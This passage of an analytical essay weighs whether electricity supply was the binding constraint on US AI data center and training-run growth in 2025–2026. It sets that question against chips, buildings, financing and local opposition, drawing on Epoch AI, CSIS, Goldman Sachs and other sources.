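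The essay then lists ways to supply 100 GW for AI by 2030. GE Vernova and Siemens alone planned to build over 200 GW of gas turbines by then. About 20% to 40% of the leading makers' revenue comes from the United States, and planners count about 80% of a gas plant's capacity as firm, so those turbines might add 32 to 64 GW of firm capacity there. Solar could add 40 GW of usable supply over five years, and flexible connections could add the 76 GW that Norris and colleagues calculated.

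Together these come to roughly 150 to 180 GW, but AI would have to share the turbines and solar farms with every other new customer. Without flexible connections, the total falls to between 72 and 104 GW, which would probably not be enough. The estimate therefore depends on flexible connections, which developers had barely tested at scale. Turbines have also become harder to get since then.

The think tank CSIS took the opposite view in its 2025 report *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which calls electricity the binding constraint on American computing and access to advanced chips a secondary concern. American generating capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW, but much of the growth was wind and solar, while coal plants closed. The grid operator PJM counts 84% of a coal plant's capacity as firm, but only 34% of a wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. Using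 these factors, CSIS found that firm capacity had stagnated or fallen. It concluded that every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of firm supply in the same region. In Northern Virginia, developers were waiting up to seven years for power.

CSIS cites xAI's rented generators in Memphis as evidence that developers care more about getting power quickly than its price. They are equally good evidence for Epoch AI's view, since xAI got power within months by paying more.

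In October 2026 Goldman Sachs warned that energy bottlenecks would stall the AI race. Jason Tofsky, its head of investment banking for digital infrastructure, called power "probably the forever bottleneck" (Mills, 2026, *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*). But part of the bank's evidence, a five-year median wait and 2,600 GW of projects, describes the queue of generators waiting to connect to the grid, and the 2,600 GW figure is out of date.

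*AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) makes a stronger case for a power limit on AI in the 2030s than in 2026. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, calculates that if American AI grew from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030 and kept that pace, it would need 500 GW by 2035. She adds that large off-grid sites need high-voltage transformers too, and that these have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Manufacturers are wary of expanding because they have been hurt by a downturn before. In 2005, after a boom in power plants had ended, the transformer maker ABB closed factories and cut 10% of the jobs in its transformer business.

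Colossus 2 shows that a well-funded developer could still equip a site of about a gigawatt in under two years. It offers little evidence about whether developers could build hundreds of gigawatts, because at that scale they could not all secure transformers by outbidding one another. Epoch AI's essay covers only the period to 2030, so it and Horton could both prove right.

### Idle chips

The most direct evidence that power was the limiting factor came from Microsoft. In November 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company could end up with chips in storage because it had nowhere to plug them in, and that he already faced this problem. CSIS had made a similar claim about the large cloud companies, without saying how many chips were idle.

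Nadella said he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling. Late grid connections can cause such a shortage, but so can a lack of electricians or building too little. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, ten months before Nadella spoke.

Some chips will always be waiting to enter service, even when power is plentiful. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters service about three months after its sale. If the stock of chips doubles every year, about 16% of it is waiting at any moment. At that rate, almost 5 GW of the 30 GW of chips sold by the end of 2025 would be waiting. Showing that power was holding back the industry would require a count of the chips that waited much longer than usual.

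Industry statements often leave unclear whether power was the limit. The large cloud companies named capacity as their limiting factor on every quarterly earnings call in 2025, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*, but capacity can mean chips, buildings or power. *Scorecard*, from the trade publication Data Center Frontier, explicitly names power, not GPUs, as the main constraint of 2025. However, the publication was grading its own prediction, which it rated a "massive hit".

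### Delayed projects

Horton cites a Bloomberg count of 12 GW of American data center campuses planned for 2026, only a third of which were under construction. SemiAnalysis has replied that such reports overstate the delays. It expected 21 GW of new American data centers in 2026, so the two figures were based on different lists of projects.

Epoch AI's records suggest that Bloomberg's count was too low. Between the end of 2025 and early November 2026, the five largest sites alone added roughly 2.5 GW of IT power, or more than 3 GW of facility power. Bloomberg's count, a third of 12 GW, comes to 4 GW, and those five sites would account for most of it. Many smaller sites were also growing, including an Anthropic site at Lake Mariner, New York, which went from 42 to 210 MW in late October. The year's total was probably well above 4 GW, though these records aren't enough to confirm SemiAnalysis's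 21 GW.

Goldman Sachs counted 86 data center projects that developers canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026. It linked 76 of them directly to local opposition, so a lack of power, equipment or money might have been the main cause for only the other ten. A faster grid connection would not have saved most of these projects. In July 2026 New York imposed a moratorium on new data centers after complaints about their effects on communities and the environment.

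Missing projects are also a poor measure of a shortage because many were never likely to happen. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (January 2026) predicted that half of all proposed data centers above 100 MW would be built, and that half of those would reach their planned power. It therefore estimated that companies would use 25% of the planned power. That estimate is probably a little low because it leaves out the power used by sites that open but fall short of their plans.

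Most delays at the largest sites lasted months rather than years, as Epoch AI's essay had predicted. A possible exception is Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, the third-largest plan in Epoch AI's ranking, which may get its full gas supply about two years late. But the largest sites are a biased sample, because a site can become one of the largest only if its developer has found power. The sample excludes projects still waiting for a connection in Northern Virginia, for example.

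### Chips and money

Chips were scarce in 2026 too. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for running finished models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. Developers have to divide their chips between serving customers and training, so a training run can be short of chips even at a site with plenty of power.

The leading developers have so far grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years. Their growth would then depend on how many chips the world produces, which depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Epoch AI had already named these in 2024 as the tightest constraints on chip production.

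Companies still seemed able to finance their expansion, but less comfortably than before. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But in June it had calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Goldman Sachs expects debt to pay for about 35% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027. If lenders became reluctant to fund them, the companies might have to cut their chip orders before they ran out of power.

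These limits also affect one another. A lender may refuse to finance chips for a site without a firm date for its power, and a developer that cannot get the newest, most efficient chips needs more power to do the same computing. In late 2025 Microsoft apparently had more chips than powered buildings. Another company could have had the reverse problem at the same time, so naming one binding limit for the whole industry is misleading.

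### Has a lack of power made any frontier run smaller?

No developer is publicly known to have shrunk a frontier training run because it could not get enough electricity. OpenAI did not say whether power was the reason it split GPT-4.5 across clusters, and Epoch AI gave other reasons for GPT-5's smaller compute.

The largest known training runs also used much less power than the largest sites had. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates, put the record at over 100 MW in August 2026, consistent with the 150 MW estimated for Grok 4. By then Colossus 2 had more than six times that much IT power. Its owner was also sharing the site with Anthropic and Cursor, so it probably did not need the whole site for one run.

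Developers have largely stopped publishing how they train their strongest models, which leaves an important gap in this evidence. On the trend that EPRI and Epoch AI described, the largest run of late 2026 would draw between 340 and 470 MW. A run of that size may have happened without being disclosed. If it hasn't, developers may have preferred to use their computing for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, or they may have been short of chips or buildings with power.

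A power shortage would also be hard to recognize from outside. A company that expects to have only 500 MW next year will order chips and plan a model for 500 MW, so it will never have to cancel a larger run. Outsiders would see a smaller model or a later release. The lack of a known case is therefore good evidence against a hard cap at the sizes reached so far, but only weak evidence that waiting for power has not delayed anyone.
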